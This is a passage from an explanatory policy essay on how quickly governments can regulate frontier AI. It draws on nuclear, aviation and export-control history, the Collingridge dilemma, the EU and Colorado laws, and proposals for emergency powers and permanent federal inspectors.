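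Keeping AI research secret would be harder to defend in court. In 1971 the government failed to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because it could not show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to block a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A law that made AI research "born secret", or classified from the moment it is created, would probably face the same test. The break-ins of 2026 give the government better evidence than it had when Mark and Scher wrote, but nothing comparable to Hiroshima.

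### The Collingridge dilemma

The British academic David Collingridge described a more general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can easily change the course of a technology while it is new, but does not yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and their customers depend on the technology and will resist change.

The EU faced the first half of this dilemma. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and ChatGPT came out 19 months later, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. Colorado's experience could fit either half. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with one based mainly on notices, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version drops "many important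 safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The timing does not show whether legislators were correcting a premature law or giving in to pressure.

However, public support for controls has grown with the industry. In a September poll reported in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Several heads of leading AI companies have also asked for a slowdown, which Collingridge's entrenched interests would not normally do.

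Delay sometimes produces better law. After ten months of argument in 1945 and 1946, Congress replaced the May-Johnson bill with one that put nuclear energy under civilian control. The gene-splicing bills that failed in the 1970s would have regulated a danger that scientists had overestimated. State legislatures can also try out different rules while Congress waits. Illinois, for example, will require yearly independent audits of frontier developers starting in 2028.

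Delay did the United States little harm in 1946, because the government already owned the bombs and the main plants. With AI, private companies keep improving the technology while legislators argue. At the rate Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024, the training compute needed for a given ability would have fallen about 30-fold between the EU's proposal of its AI Act and the Act's entry into force. A developer may also publish a model's weights, which nobody can then recall. Mark and Scher point out that governments usually adapt after a disaster, as when the United States created its aviation regulator after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They doubt that adapting after a disaster would be soon enough for an AI system more capable than people.

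Delay is easier to justify for rules that would be hard to undo, such as a permanent ban on state AI laws. It makes much less sense for requirements to report incidents or give notice of large training runs, which place little burden on developers and would give legislators some of the knowledge they lack. Congress has been negotiating both kinds of rule together, so the reporting requirements have had to wait for a deal on preempting state laws.

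### Ways to act faster

A new campaign group called Irreplaceable wants to halt frontier AI development, partly to give Congress time to write good laws. But Congress or the president would have to decide quickly to make a halt compulsory. Preparing before an emergency is more practical.

Legislators can set the purpose of a law and let officials adjust its numerical thresholds. This allows quick changes but does not guarantee them. The European Commission, for example, has the power to adjust its compute threshold but has not done so. Requiring officials to review the threshold every year and publish their reasons would put some pressure on them to keep it up to date. In the United States, the law would also have to grant this power clearly to survive a challenge under the major questions doctrine.

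Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from the usual comment periods, White House reviews and paperwork approvals. The exemption could save most of a year, but it would remove outsiders' main chance to catch mistakes. An interim rule is a reasonable compromise because it takes effect at once, like the November rule on rented chips, and officials can revise it after receiving comments.

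Emergency powers need expiry dates, which the June letter lacked and the FRONTIER Act would provide. But expiry dates do little if officials can keep renewing an order themselves, as the bill would allow. After the main US export control law expired in 2001, presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in place until Congress replaced the law in 2018. Requiring a judge's approval for any renewal after the first would be a firmer limit.

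Congress can also write laws before it needs them, and after a shock it tends to use whatever text is ready. The Patriot Act, which President George W. Bush signed 45 days after the attacks of 11 September, included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had wanted for years. A ready draft can still be bad, as the May-Johnson bill showed, so critics need time to examine it in advance. The AI bills of 2026 have already had some of this scrutiny. More than two dozen House members have also joined a new AI caucus that plans to investigate serious AI failures and inform Congress's response, according to Lau and colleagues.

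The remedy most relevant to June is a permanent inspection staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, so it already knows about a reactor if an accident happens. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed something similar for AI, with government testing of high-risk systems before release and federal inspectors who could order an emergency shutdown. But her plan would also require Congress, the slowest part of the government, to approve a charter for every AI company worth $1 billion or more, which would slow down a routine decision.

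Inspectors would need competitive pay, legal protection from political dismissal and the right to publish at least a summary of their findings. With such a staff, the commerce secretary could have checked Amazon's report on Fable against the government's own tests before ordering a shutdown. Obernolte's $100 million a year for CAISI, less than the two AI campaign groups spent on the midterms, would pay for a good start.
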